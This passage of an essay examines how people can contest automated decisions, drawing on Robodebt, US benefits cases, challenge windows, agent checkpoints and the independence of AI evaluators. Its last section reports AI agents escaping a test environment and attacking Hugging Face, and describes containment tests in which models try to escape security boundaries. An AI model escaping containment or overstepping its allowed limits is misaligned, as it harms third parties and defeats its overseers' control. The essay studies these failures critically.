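The audit still suggests that appeals leave many wrongful refusals uncorrected. At the audit's error rate of 13 per cent, about 530,000 of the 4.1 million refusals in 2024 would have been wrong. Insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals on appeal, so even if every reversal corrected a mistake, some 150,000 wrongful refusals would have remained. This is a rough estimate from a small, older sample.

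HHS OIG also reported that some insurers had refused valid requests because they applied criteria that aren't in Medicare's rules. Others had made human or software errors, or had asked for more documents when the medical records on file were sufficient. A patient who appealed a refusal over missing documents might have had to prove something the insurer could already see in the file.

### Contracts, online posts and blockchains

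Companies that lose a government contract rarely object, even though they have lawyers and a financial reason to do so. *Assessing Bid Protests of U.S. Department of Defense Procurements* (RAND, 2018) found protests against fewer than 0.3 per cent of US defence contracts. Bidders filed 1,803 cases of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the annual report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO upheld 16 per cent of the protests it decided on their merits, but protesters got some relief in 52 per cent of cases, mainly because agencies often changed course before the GAO could rule. Many challenges to insurers also succeeded because the insurer gave way.

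Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute with a platform to a certified body outside the courts. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. Platforms don't have to follow the bodies' decisions. The number of disputes is tiny compared with the billions of restrictions in the EU's public database, though many users complain to the platform itself first. Some reversals are also weak evidence that the original decision was wrong, because Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, finds for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the disputed content.

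Successful fraud proofs on the large optimistic rollups are very rare. This could mean that the threat of losing a bond deters false results, or that few people check. The lack of successful challenges is more reassuring here than in a benefits office, because anyone can repeat the calculation. Disputes about facts outside the blockchain are resolved less reliably. In March 2025, the token holders who settle disputes for the betting site Polymarket wrongly decided, despite objections, that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although no one had signed one. A single holder reportedly controlled about a quarter of the votes.

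### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government kept losing challenges to a rule but went on using it. From 2016, the benefits agency compared the income that recipients had reported with the tax office's records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for much longer periods, often a year. The software, which didn't need AI for this, spread each total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as what the person had actually earned in each one.

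Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$26,000, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while claiming. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000. In Toulmin's terms, the data are true, but the warrant is that people earn the same amount every fortnight. That is false for people with irregular work, who were the very people likely to move on and off benefits.

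Before Robodebt, staff used their legal powers to get payslips from employers. Robodebt made recipients disprove the average themselves, sometimes with payslips more than five years old. If they didn't respond, the government used the average to calculate a debt, which it could recover from their tax refunds.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging a person's income couldn't establish a debt. He decided four more cases the same way that year. The government could have appealed to the tribunal's upper level, which published its decisions, but instead it accepted the result for each person and went on averaging everyone else's income. The lower level didn't publish its rulings on benefits, so other recipients couldn't find or cite them.

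Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, and the government reduced it to zero before the court could rule. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, had already lost her tax refund to the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded in her case that the debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averages alone.

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, as Justice Bernard Murphy found when he approved a class-action settlement in 2021. The settlement provided A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging wasn't consistent with the law. It also heard from the mothers of two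 young men who had killed themselves after being pursued for debts under the scheme. In September 2025, after claimants used the commission's evidence to reopen the case, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Robodebt also shows that a high success rate for challenges does not mean that most errors are corrected. A government that gives way to everyone who objects can report that every challenge succeeds while it collects unlawful debts from everyone else. Giving way costs little if few people object, and it prevents a ruling that others could use. KFF suspects that insurers that reverse almost every appealed refusal of nursing care are doing a milder version of this.

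The benefits office could do the same to its tenants. If the tenant sends in her bank statement, the review officer may restore her payment but leave the rule about regular deposits unchanged. The agent would then make the same mistake about the next person whose brother repays a loan. To prevent this, the office could be required, within a fixed time after losing, either to appeal or to stop using the rule and recheck every open case that relied on it. Decision records would make those cases easy to find, since each one lists the rule applied.

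### What a challenger needs to know

Other recipients would have learned from Carney's rulings that they had something to contest. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask what information an ordinary person needs to contest a decision. They distinguish evidence good enough to make the decision-maker look again from evidence good enough to reverse the decision, and think the lower standard should be enough to start a review. A note from the tenant's brother might meet the lower standard, while last year's bank statement might meet the higher one. If the office required the statement before reviewing the decision, the tenant could miss the deadline while waiting for her bank.

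Huang and Grote also explain when counterfactuals help. Employers that used personality tests turned away Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder. It would have helped him to learn that a higher score would have got him an interview. But he would also have had to show that his illness lowered his score and didn't affect his work.

Many counterfactuals about a decision can be true at once, so an employer can leave out the damaging ones. It might tell a rejected applicant that another year's experience would have got her the job, but not that being white would have done so too. Checking a few obvious counterfactuals can also miss discrimination, because changing only an applicant's race, or only her sex, might make no difference, while changing both would reverse the decision. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of suspect features.

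For simple errors in the data, Huang and Grote recommend asking the person affected to correct them, which takes much less work. For example, if a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debts, it should show the applicant its record and ask her to correct it.

Huang and Grote would also let people ask the system their own "what if" questions, but would limit the number, because someone could use many answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. The tenant could ask what the agent would have proposed if it had seen two years of data. She might not think of that question, though, so they suggest giving people a case worker to help them find such questions, much as a doctor asks about habits that a patient hadn't connected with a headache. They accept that this would be expensive.

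Freiesleben and colleagues add a way to measure how arbitrary a decision is. Developers could usually have trained many models that fit the evidence equally well. Suppose 60 out of 100 such models would classify the tenant's deposits as income and 40 would not. At least 40 of the models are wrong whether or not the deposits were income, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance of error is at least as large as the share of models in the minority. Given that risk, she could reasonably ask the office not to stop her rent money.

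Agreement among the models would be much less informative. If all 100 had used only the same six months of data, they could all miss the loan. The test measures how well the available data support the decision, but the tenant's complaint is that the data left something out, so she also needs a right to submit new evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence never increases an ideal decision-maker's expected number of mistakes, but a real office also has to spend time reading it.

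They argue that EU data protection law may already give people rights to this kind of information. But the right to contest covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and an office could argue that the caseworker made the decision by adopting the agent's proposal. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a 2023 case about credit scores, which would make that defence harder.

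People may need help as well as information to challenge a decision. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design. The experts considered a French algorithm for detecting welfare fraud from the viewpoints of the agency and of a fictional claimant flagged by the algorithm. One said that people can't properly use a right to contest "without assistance". Others said that individual complaints rarely change a system. The group was small, the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts, and none of the experts was interviewed as a claimant. But their doubts about individual complaints fit what happened to Carney's rulings.

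### Objections written by AI

A chatbot can provide some of that assistance for almost nothing. Free services such as Fight Health Insurance turn a patient's refusal letter into a draft appeal. The tenant could paste in the office's letter, learn that a repaid loan isn't income, and get a clear objection within minutes.

Chatbots have made appeals easier to write, but there is little sign so far that this has led many more people to appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals appealed was 11.7 per cent in 2023 and 11.5 per cent in 2024, when chatbots were already widely available. Later figures might differ, but a chatbot can't help someone who never opens the decision letter, and it can't supply missing evidence such as a bank statement.

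Some forums have had the opposite problem of too many challenges. In 2025, the GAO warned bidders about protests that cited nonexistent decisions, a common error in text written by language models, and it dismissed protests by one company that repeatedly cited such decisions. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reports of security flaws because AI-written reports were overwhelming them. Fewer than one in twenty of the previous year's reports had identified a real flaw. One expert whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed predicted that institutions that handled challenges properly would be "submerged by requests".

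An office should respond by asking for details it can check, such as the date of the loan and the name of the bank. The review officer could then ignore the prose and look for the payment. A model can invent a loan as easily as a legal citation, but the bank would have no record of it. The office shouldn't charge a fee, which would have the same drawback as a bond, or reject objections because a machine wrote them, since most genuine ones will soon be partly machine-written.

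### Reaching the people who don't object

If 300 tenants object to the rule about regular deposits, the office could also hear the issues they share in one case and apply the result to all of them. This would save time, and it would make the tactic used in Robodebt harder, because the office couldn't end the dispute by restoring one tenant's payment. Each tenant would still need a separate decision on facts that only she can prove.

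An organisation could bring a case on behalf of people who don't know they have one. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) argues that such organisations can challenge the rules behind automated decisions, as well as their effects on individuals. It also lists obstacles. Courts often require proof that a particular person was harmed, which is hard to supply when an AI system harms very many people slightly. The cases are so expensive that some organisations have to crowdfund them. Critics also ask who chose these groups to speak for the public. A benefits office could avoid much of this by giving tenants' associations standing to contest its published rules directly. Such groups can afford only a few cases, though, so they will probably choose the ones they expect to win and may never challenge an obscure mistake.

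Random audits can find mistakes that nobody has noticed. Suppose the office proposes to stop 1,000 payments, and tenants object as often and as successfully as people did in Medicare Advantage. The office would correct 93 decisions, and 885 would go unchallenged. If it then picked 100 of the 885 at random, telephoned those tenants and found ten mistakes, it could estimate that almost 90 of the unchallenged decisions were wrong, nearly as many as the objections had corrected. If several of the ten mistakes involved repaid loans, the office could search the other 785 cases for the same mistake before the first of the month.

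## Which actions should wait, and for how long

If the office hasn't finished that search by the first of the month, it has to decide whether to keep paying people in the meantime. It can't delay everything an agent does, and some actions, such as blocking a fraudulent transfer, are useless if they come late. American judges faced the same choice over benefits in the 1970s and gave different answers in two cases six years apart.

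### Welfare and disability benefits

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), twenty New York City residents complained that officials had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without a hearing. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing counselling for drug addiction, although he said he didn't use drugs. Officials restored the payments the day after he filed his complaint.

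By the time the justices heard the case, the city was giving recipients some warning. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor then sent a letter with reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review, but could argue only in writing. If that official agreed with the supervisor, the payments stopped at once, and the recipient could get a full hearing only afterwards. State rules required that hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within another 12, but officials didn't keep to these limits.

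The Court held that the city had to offer recipients a hearing before it stopped their welfare payments, not just afterwards. A person wrongly cut off may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and the struggle to find food makes it harder to argue with the agency. The hearing didn't have to resemble a trial, but recipients had to be able to appear in person, present evidence and question opposing witnesses. The official in charge had to give reasons and couldn't have taken part in the decision under review. The Court didn't consider seven days' notice too short in itself, though it thought some cases might need longer.

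The city had argued that holding hearings only after termination saves money and staff time, because most recipients don't challenge the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the city would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people while they waited for a hearing, but thought the city could limit this cost by holding hearings quickly. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying money it had never owed, even to people who had defrauded it.

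In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It reasoned that these benefits don't depend on financial need, so a disabled worker may have savings or family income, or may qualify for other aid. It also reasoned that officials can usually decide disability cases by reading doctors' reports, whereas a welfare case often depends on whether the official believes what someone says.

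In *Mathews*, the agency sent Eldridge a questionnaire, told him its provisional view, summarised its evidence and let him reply in writing before it stopped his payments. His representative could inspect the whole file. The dispute was only about whether he should also have had a hearing before the payments stopped, so the case does not give agencies permission to act first and listen later. A benefits office that stopped the tenant's payment and then wrote to tell her would be giving her much less than Eldridge got.

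Still, a worker who lost his benefits had to ask for reconsideration before he could get a hearing, and more than a year could pass between his last payment and a decision after the hearing. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the parents and children had to sleep in one bed. The majority replied, in effect, that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

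The U.S. Supreme Court named three factors for deciding how much procedure someone should get before the government acts:

- the private interest that the action will affect
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguards would cost

On the first factor, the tenant's case is much closer to *Goldberg*. She receives the housing payment because she can't afford the rent without it. On the second, her case falls between the two. The bank data don't show what the deposits were for, so the office needs to hear from her, but she can prove her answer with a document. Any cut to the payment should therefore wait for her reply. Most tenants could reply in writing, and the office should offer a telephone call or a meeting to those who would struggle to write.

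### Putting numbers on the wait

The Court didn't explain how to weigh the factors against one another. As a rough guide, an office could delay a kind of action if

e × q × H > C

Here e is the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, and q is the chance that someone corrects a wrong one during the window. H is the harm that a timely correction prevents, and C is the loss from delay per proposal. The first *Mathews* factor corresponds to H, the second to e and q, and the third to C.

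In an invented example, 4 per cent of proposed stops are wrong, 30 per cent of those mistakes are corrected during the waiting window, each timely correction avoids €3,000 of harm, and delay costs €20 per proposal. Waiting then avoids an average of 0.04 × 0.30 × €3,000, or €36, of harm per proposal, which is more than the cost of delay. If only 5 per cent of the mistakes are corrected during the window, the average falls to €6 and the delay isn't worth it.

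H covers only the harm that repaying the rent wouldn't undo, such as the chance of an eviction.

An office could easily overestimate q by using the success rate of appeals. If only one in ten wrongly treated tenants objects and 80 per cent of them win, the window corrects 8 per cent of the mistakes, and the gain is €9.60. An office that put 80 per cent into the formula would calculate a gain of €96.

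If q is low, the office can try to raise it before giving up on the window. Suppose telephoning every tenant adds €10 to the cost of each proposal and raises the share of mistakes corrected from 5 to 30 per cent. The gain rises from €6 to €36 and the cost from €20 to €30, so the window becomes worthwhile.

The cost of delay depends mostly on whose payments continue. If the office sends its letters early in the month, the window can close before the next payment is due, and only the tenants who object receive extra money. If 25 of 1,000 tenants object without good grounds and each gets another €600 that the office never recovers, the office loses €15,000. Letters and staff add €5,000, for a total of €20,000, or €20 per proposal.

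If the office sent the letters late and paid all 1,000 tenants for another month, 960 of them would each receive €600 they weren't owed. That would cost €576 per proposal, less whatever the office recovered, and no plausible error rate would justify the delay. An office that finds waiting too expensive should first check whether it could send its letters earlier.

Unfounded objections could also cancel out the window's benefit. With these figures, that happens once more than 51 tenants in 1,000 object without good grounds. The majority in *Mathews* expected most recipients to use every stage of review if their benefits continued until the review ended. The office therefore needs to reject unfounded objections quickly.

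The office may not know its own error rate. In *Mathews*, the two sides derived reversal rates from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent for the same system. The highest rate counted only people who had appealed after losing at reconsideration. The rate for all denials was 12.2 per cent, or 3.3 per cent excluding cases already corrected at reconsideration. As in Medicare Advantage, new evidence could lead to a reversal even if the original decision was not a mistake, so the office would do better to rely on random checks of unchallenged decisions.

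The formula also leaves out considerations that are hard to quantify. In *Goldberg*, the justices connected welfare with people's dignity. A tenant who loses after a fair hearing has at least had someone answer her. The formula omits incentives too. Officials who expect objections may check a case more carefully before they write to anyone, but a guaranteed extra month of rent may lead people to object even when they have no grounds.

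The formula also doesn't account for who bears the loss. A public office can spread a wrongly paid €600 across its budget, whereas a tenant who loses her flat bears the whole loss herself. The Court fairly replied that money spent protecting ineligible people may come from what the programme has for eligible ones. But an average can hide severe losses like Eldridge's. An average harm of €3,000 may consist of many tenants who borrow from a relative and a few who become homeless. An office should therefore delay any action that threatens someone's home, and keep the calculation for smaller matters, such as whether to delay a €30 deduction.

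### Choosing which steps to delay

An agent takes many steps before it stops a payment, and pausing at each one would be useless. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that people who must constantly approve an agent's steps get tired and start to click without reading. They would put a checkpoint just before an action if it is consequential and hard to reverse, if uncertainty is high, or if it affects someone other than the person who gave the agent its task, such as the tenant. They argue that a checkpoint after the payment has stopped or a message has gone out comes too late.

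The benefits agent could read bank data, classify deposits and draft letters without a pause. It should wait before it stops a payment, tells a landlord that the tenant's benefits are under review, or reports her for fraud. The last two actions are easy to overlook because no money moves, but they are harder to undo than a stopped payment, since a landlord will remember an accusation even if the office withdraws it.

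There is little public information about where developers put these checkpoints. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mainly technical documentation and governance material. Forty were clear about how the agent's access to tools worked, and 37 about how the system recorded its actions. Only six were clear about where the checkpoints were, two about how to recover from a mistake, and one about how anyone could contest an action.

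Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and a company may have controls that it doesn't publish. Even so, an outsider could rarely have learned from these documents whether an agent would wait for an objection. They also note that a system may have a checkpoint for deleting files but none for sending messages. An office that buys an agent should ask about each consequential action separately, because "human approval" in a brochure may cover only one of them.

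### Reasons, review and timing in European law

The two American cases bind only government. European rules on automated decisions also cover private companies, but they are much more definite about explanations than about timing. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, outlines the relevant parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, and of the AI Act. They compare with the American cases as follows:

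| Source of the right | Reasons | Human review | Before or after the decision takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg* | Notice that details the reasons | A hearing before an impartial official | Before |
| *Mathews* | The reasons and a summary of the evidence | Officials consider a written reply, and a judge within the agency can hold a hearing later | The reply comes before, the hearing after |
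| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the expected consequences | Human intervention in decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects | No fixed waiting period |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | None in the wording that Douglas quotes | The wording refers to a decision already taken |

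Douglas also lists Article 86 as a source of human oversight, but the passage he quotes grants only an explanation.

Neither European text would require the office to keep paying the tenant's rent while she challenged the decision, though national benefits law or the office's own rules might. She could ask for a person to intervene as soon as the letter arrived, but if nobody looked at her request until the fifth of the month, she would already have missed a payment. The office might also argue that the GDPR right doesn't apply because a caseworker adopted the agent's proposal.

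An unreliable explanation can waste the time she has. Douglas points out that the usual techniques for explaining complex models, including large language models, only approximate how the model reached its output. If the office sent her such an approximation, she could spend the whole window disproving a reason that played no part in the decision. He would allow full automation only with models simple enough for people to trace from input to output. A less drastic option would be to start the window only when the office has sent her the facts and the rule it is prepared to defend.

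Douglas also wouldn't automate predictions about what people will do, such as whether a borrower will default or a student will drop out. A challenge window is weak protection against these predictions. The tenant can show that last year's €1,200 was a loan, but no bank statement could disprove a prediction that she will hide income next year. In the formula, q would be close to zero, but that wouldn't justify letting the agent act at once. The office shouldn't stop anyone's rent on the basis of such a prediction, because even a longer wait wouldn't help the tenant challenge it.

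### How long a window should last

A window has to be long enough for someone to notice the decision, obtain evidence, prepare a challenge and file it, with a margin in case something goes wrong. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AGNT2*, derive a window this way for a proposed blockchain on which AI agents would hire and pay one another. As in other optimistic rollups, the operator's results would stand unless someone proved within the window that they were wrong. The tenant's times in this comparison are invented:

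| Step | A computer checking AGNT2 | The tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the decision | No allowance, because the computer is already watching | 4 days to receive and open the letter |
| Obtain the evidence | 1 to 5 minutes to download the data | 10 days for the bank to send an old statement |
| Prepare the challenge | Under 2 minutes to repeat the calculation and build a proof | 3 days to get help from an advice centre |
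| File it | Under 5 minutes | 1 day |
| Total | About 8 to 12 minutes at worst | 18 days |

Ruan and Zhang set the window at one hour to allow for data outages and computers that need restarting. They describe this as a margin of five to seven times. For disputes between two agents that deal with each other directly, they allow four hours because both sides' computers might be offline at once.

They suggest that on a faster underlying blockchain, the one-hour window could shrink to 10 to 15 minutes. Filing would then take seconds, but downloading and checking could still take up to seven minutes, so the window would be about twice the time needed, or less. An outage that would have left time to file in the original window might outlast the shorter one. The design is also untested. For one version of the dispute process, they give 24 hours on a test network and leave the length for real use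 to later work.

Some mistakes would go uncorrected in this design however long the window was. A checker can prove that the operator recorded a payment wrongly, but not that a translation an agent paid for was fluent but meaningless.

A fivefold margin would give the tenant 90 days, which is more than she needs. An outage can turn a one-minute download into half an hour, but a bank that usually takes ten days is unlikely to take fifty. Ten spare days would give her four weeks in total.

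The office can shorten the wait by setting separate deadlines for objecting and for sending proof. To object, the tenant only has to open the letter, get advice and reply, which takes eight days on these figures. A two-week window would leave her six days to spare. Her objection would put the stop on hold, and she could then have another few weeks to send the bank statement. For tenants who don't object, the decision would become final after two weeks instead of four.

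An objection also needs time to take effect. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice, who lets a trading bot make trades of up to $50,000 but may want to cancel that permission while a trade is pending. Trades above $10,000 have to wait about 13 minutes, the time the blockchain takes to add 64 blocks of new entries. A cancellation becomes final after about 20 blocks, or four minutes. They conclude that the delay must be longer than the time a cancellation takes, with a margin.

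Suppose the bot submits a $50,000 trade and Alice cancels its permission five blocks later. The cancellation becomes final at block 25, and the system refuses the trade at block 64. If she cancels at block 50 instead, that becomes final only at block 70, after the trade has gone through. Alice therefore has 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes, to cancel safely, although the window is nominally 13 minutes long.

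In their formal proof, Ramil and colleagues wrongly assume that any cancellation made before the window ends is early enough. Their own example of block 50 shows that one made late in the window may fail. The correct deadline is the end of the window minus the time a cancellation takes.

They also calculate the delay from the speed of the blockchain and allow no time for Alice to notice a problem. In the example she is already alert, because the system has just warned her that the bot is responding unusually slowly. A nine-minute delay wouldn't help her if the trade came while she was asleep.

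Benefits offices have the same problem, although their process is slower. If an office sends its payment instructions to the bank three days before the first of the month, an objection made the day before payment may come too late to save the rent. The office shouldn't give people a deadline by which an objection is already useless. It could close the objection window before it sends the instructions and state that deadline in the letter. Or it could keep the window open longer and arrange an emergency payment for anyone who objects after the instructions have gone.

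### Emergencies

In *Goldberg*, the justices accepted that officials sometimes have to act before a hearing. They cited cases in which officials had seized food unfit to eat and a mislabelled vitamin product. In such cases, delay could harm the public, and the owner's interest in keeping the goods mattered less.

Suppose a bank's AI agent sees that €8,000 is about to go from a pensioner's account to a suspected fraudster, and agents like it are right about such transfers 60 per cent of the time. If the bank can't recover the money, letting the transfer go ahead while people argue would cost €4,800 on average. A mistaken one-day hold might cost the customer €50, so the agent should block the transfer at once.

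An emergency justifies only the smallest action that prevents the harm, for as long as it takes someone to review the case, so it doesn't justify the agent closing her account. The bank could hold that one transfer for 24 hours, leave her other payments alone, and telephone her the same day. The hold should expire automatically unless someone at the bank confirms it within those 24 hours.

The automatic expiry is important because reviews run late. New York's officials missed their own time limits for hearings, and disabled workers waited more than a year. In *Mathews*, the justices counted the possible length of a wrongful loss as part of the harm. An agency has little reason to hurry if it keeps the benefit of its action until the review ends, but it has to hurry if the action lapses on a fixed date.

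People with emergency powers are also tempted to call ordinary cases urgent. The letters terminating the humanities grants cited exceptional circumstances to justify skipping the usual notice. An agent's claim that a case is urgent is a self-assessment, so the operator should define in advance which facts count as an emergency and check them against an independent record where possible. The operator should also track how often the agent uses the emergency route and how often reviewers agree that the case was urgent. If reviewers reject half of these cases, the definition is too loose.

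The tenant's case isn't an emergency, because the office loses at most a few months' payments if it waits. But if someone broke into her benefits account and redirected the next payment to a stranger, the agent should block the change of bank details immediately and keep paying into her old account while a caseworker calls her.

### Agents too fast for step-by-step review

A trading agent can act thousands of times while a person reads one proposal, so outsiders can't challenge each action beforehand. They can instead challenge the agent's permission to take a class of actions. The operator would describe the class, publish its limits, wait for objections, and then let the agent act within those limits without further delay.

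Ramil and colleagues use a version of this. Their system checks the bot's identity and permission once and stores the result for a short, fixed period, unless Alice cancels the permission first. Small trades then go ahead immediately, and only trades above $10,000 are delayed by 64 blocks.

In Ruan and Zhang's design, two agents that often deal with each other can put down deposits and exchange thousands of signed messages directly. They record up to 1,000 of these interactions on the blockchain at a time. If one agent closes the arrangement without the other's agreement, the other can submit a more recent signed balance during the four-hour window. The agents wait only once, at the end, and can owe each other no more than their deposits cover.

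A benefits office could approve some classes of action without much risk. The agent might send reminders, request missing documents, or restart payments that the office stopped by mistake. It might also stop a payment without a further wait if the claimant has confirmed in writing that the money was income. The tenant hasn't confirmed anything, so her case would go through the ordinary window.

The approval needs to limit the total for each person affected and for each day, as well as the size of each action. Otherwise, Alice's bot could make six trades of $9,000 and move $54,000 without any delay, and an agent could remove a tenant's whole payment through a series of small reductions. The approval should also expire on a set date, or earlier if the operator replaces the underlying model, because outsiders had a chance to object only to the old model.

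The operator also needs to know how much the agent can do before an order to stop reaches it. If an agent handles 100 cases a minute and can keep working for five minutes after the office withdraws its permission, it can handle another 500 cases. An office that could cope with only 50 mistakes would have to slow the agent to ten cases a minute or get the order to it within 30 seconds.

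## Who checks the checkers: AI developers' decisions to train and release

The benefits office's agent runs on a model that an AI developer decided to train, release to its own staff and then sell. The tenant had no chance to object at any of these stages, yet a developer's decisions can do far more damage than a benefits office's. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

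Since then, the largest developers have promised to justify more of their decisions and to let outsiders check them. It is hard to find outsiders who know enough to do this and are independent of the developer.

### Four ways to depend on the company under review

A reviewer can depend on the company it reviews for its appointment, funding, access to evidence or methods. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is fairly independent financially. It is funded by donations, and its *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. But developers give it free access to their models, and it needs their cooperation for most of its work. METR marks 19 of the 22 risk assessments on that page as partnerships. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and test without permission.

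A developer that dislikes a review can choose someone else next time, so even an unpaid reviewer has a reason to soften its findings if it wants to be invited back.

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, but an industry can't count on donors to pay for all its inspections either. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian makes this point in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), arguing that evaluators need a viable business model.

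Independence of method is the easiest kind to overlook. Suppose two AI models each miss 20 of 100 planted faults. They would both miss about four if their mistakes were unrelated, but ten if they had learned from similar data and shared half their blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of tests. The stronger models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

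### What auditing changed after Enron

Financial auditors faced these problems long before AI evaluators. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Refusing to approve the accounts would have put both sums at risk. Enron collapsed in 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit and required the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years. The Act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, though companies still pay their own auditors. It also created the PCAOB to inspect auditors, who had until then largely supervised one another.

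It is hard to tell how much this helped, because so much changed at once. The number of companies correcting their published accounts rose until 2006 and then fell for years, but the fall could mean either that companies made fewer mistakes or that fewer mistakes were found. Some countries didn't let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, which allowed Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) to make a better comparison, between foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors faced inspection and those whose auditors didn't. Auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a company might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in companies' financial controls. This is good evidence for inspecting auditors, but it has little bearing on the limits on consulting.

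The clearest evidence on how appointment and payment affect auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than those chosen by factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, and measuring pollution is much easier than judging the risks of an AI model.

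Inspectors need watching too. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because some of its senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture would probably break American auditing rules if they applied to AI evaluators. Those rules bar auditors from significant joint business with a company they audit. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Nobody has shown that the relationship has influenced a finding,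 but the post-Enron auditing rules apply even without such proof. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting remain unsettled.

### Developers that use their own models as checkers

Some of the evidence that developers offer comes from their own models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

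The disclosure cautions readers but doesn't estimate how large the error might be. The ratings could overstate Claude's contribution if the model favours work like its own, or understate it if the model has no record of how much a researcher relied on Claude's advice. If the same model rated every month in the same way, the rise is more trustworthy than the level, because a constant bias would affect all the months alike. An outside reviewer could check the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's answers.

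OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A successful escape is good evidence of a hole, because engineers can find the connection in a network log without trusting the model. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that there is no hole, because the model may have missed the same one the engineers missed, or may not have tried very hard.

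Outside reviewers are also tempted to use AI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers, two of them from METR, examined the records of the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The reviewers were unusually open about this, and readers of any such report need the same information to judge how far to rely on it.

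### Reviews that arrive after the release

The Hugging Face review took place after the attack, so it couldn't have prevented the attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers saw the internal records because OpenAI let them. According to Mother Jones, they spent only six days at the company, over three visits.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. They had raised the danger in time, but they couldn't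 make the company delay the tests.

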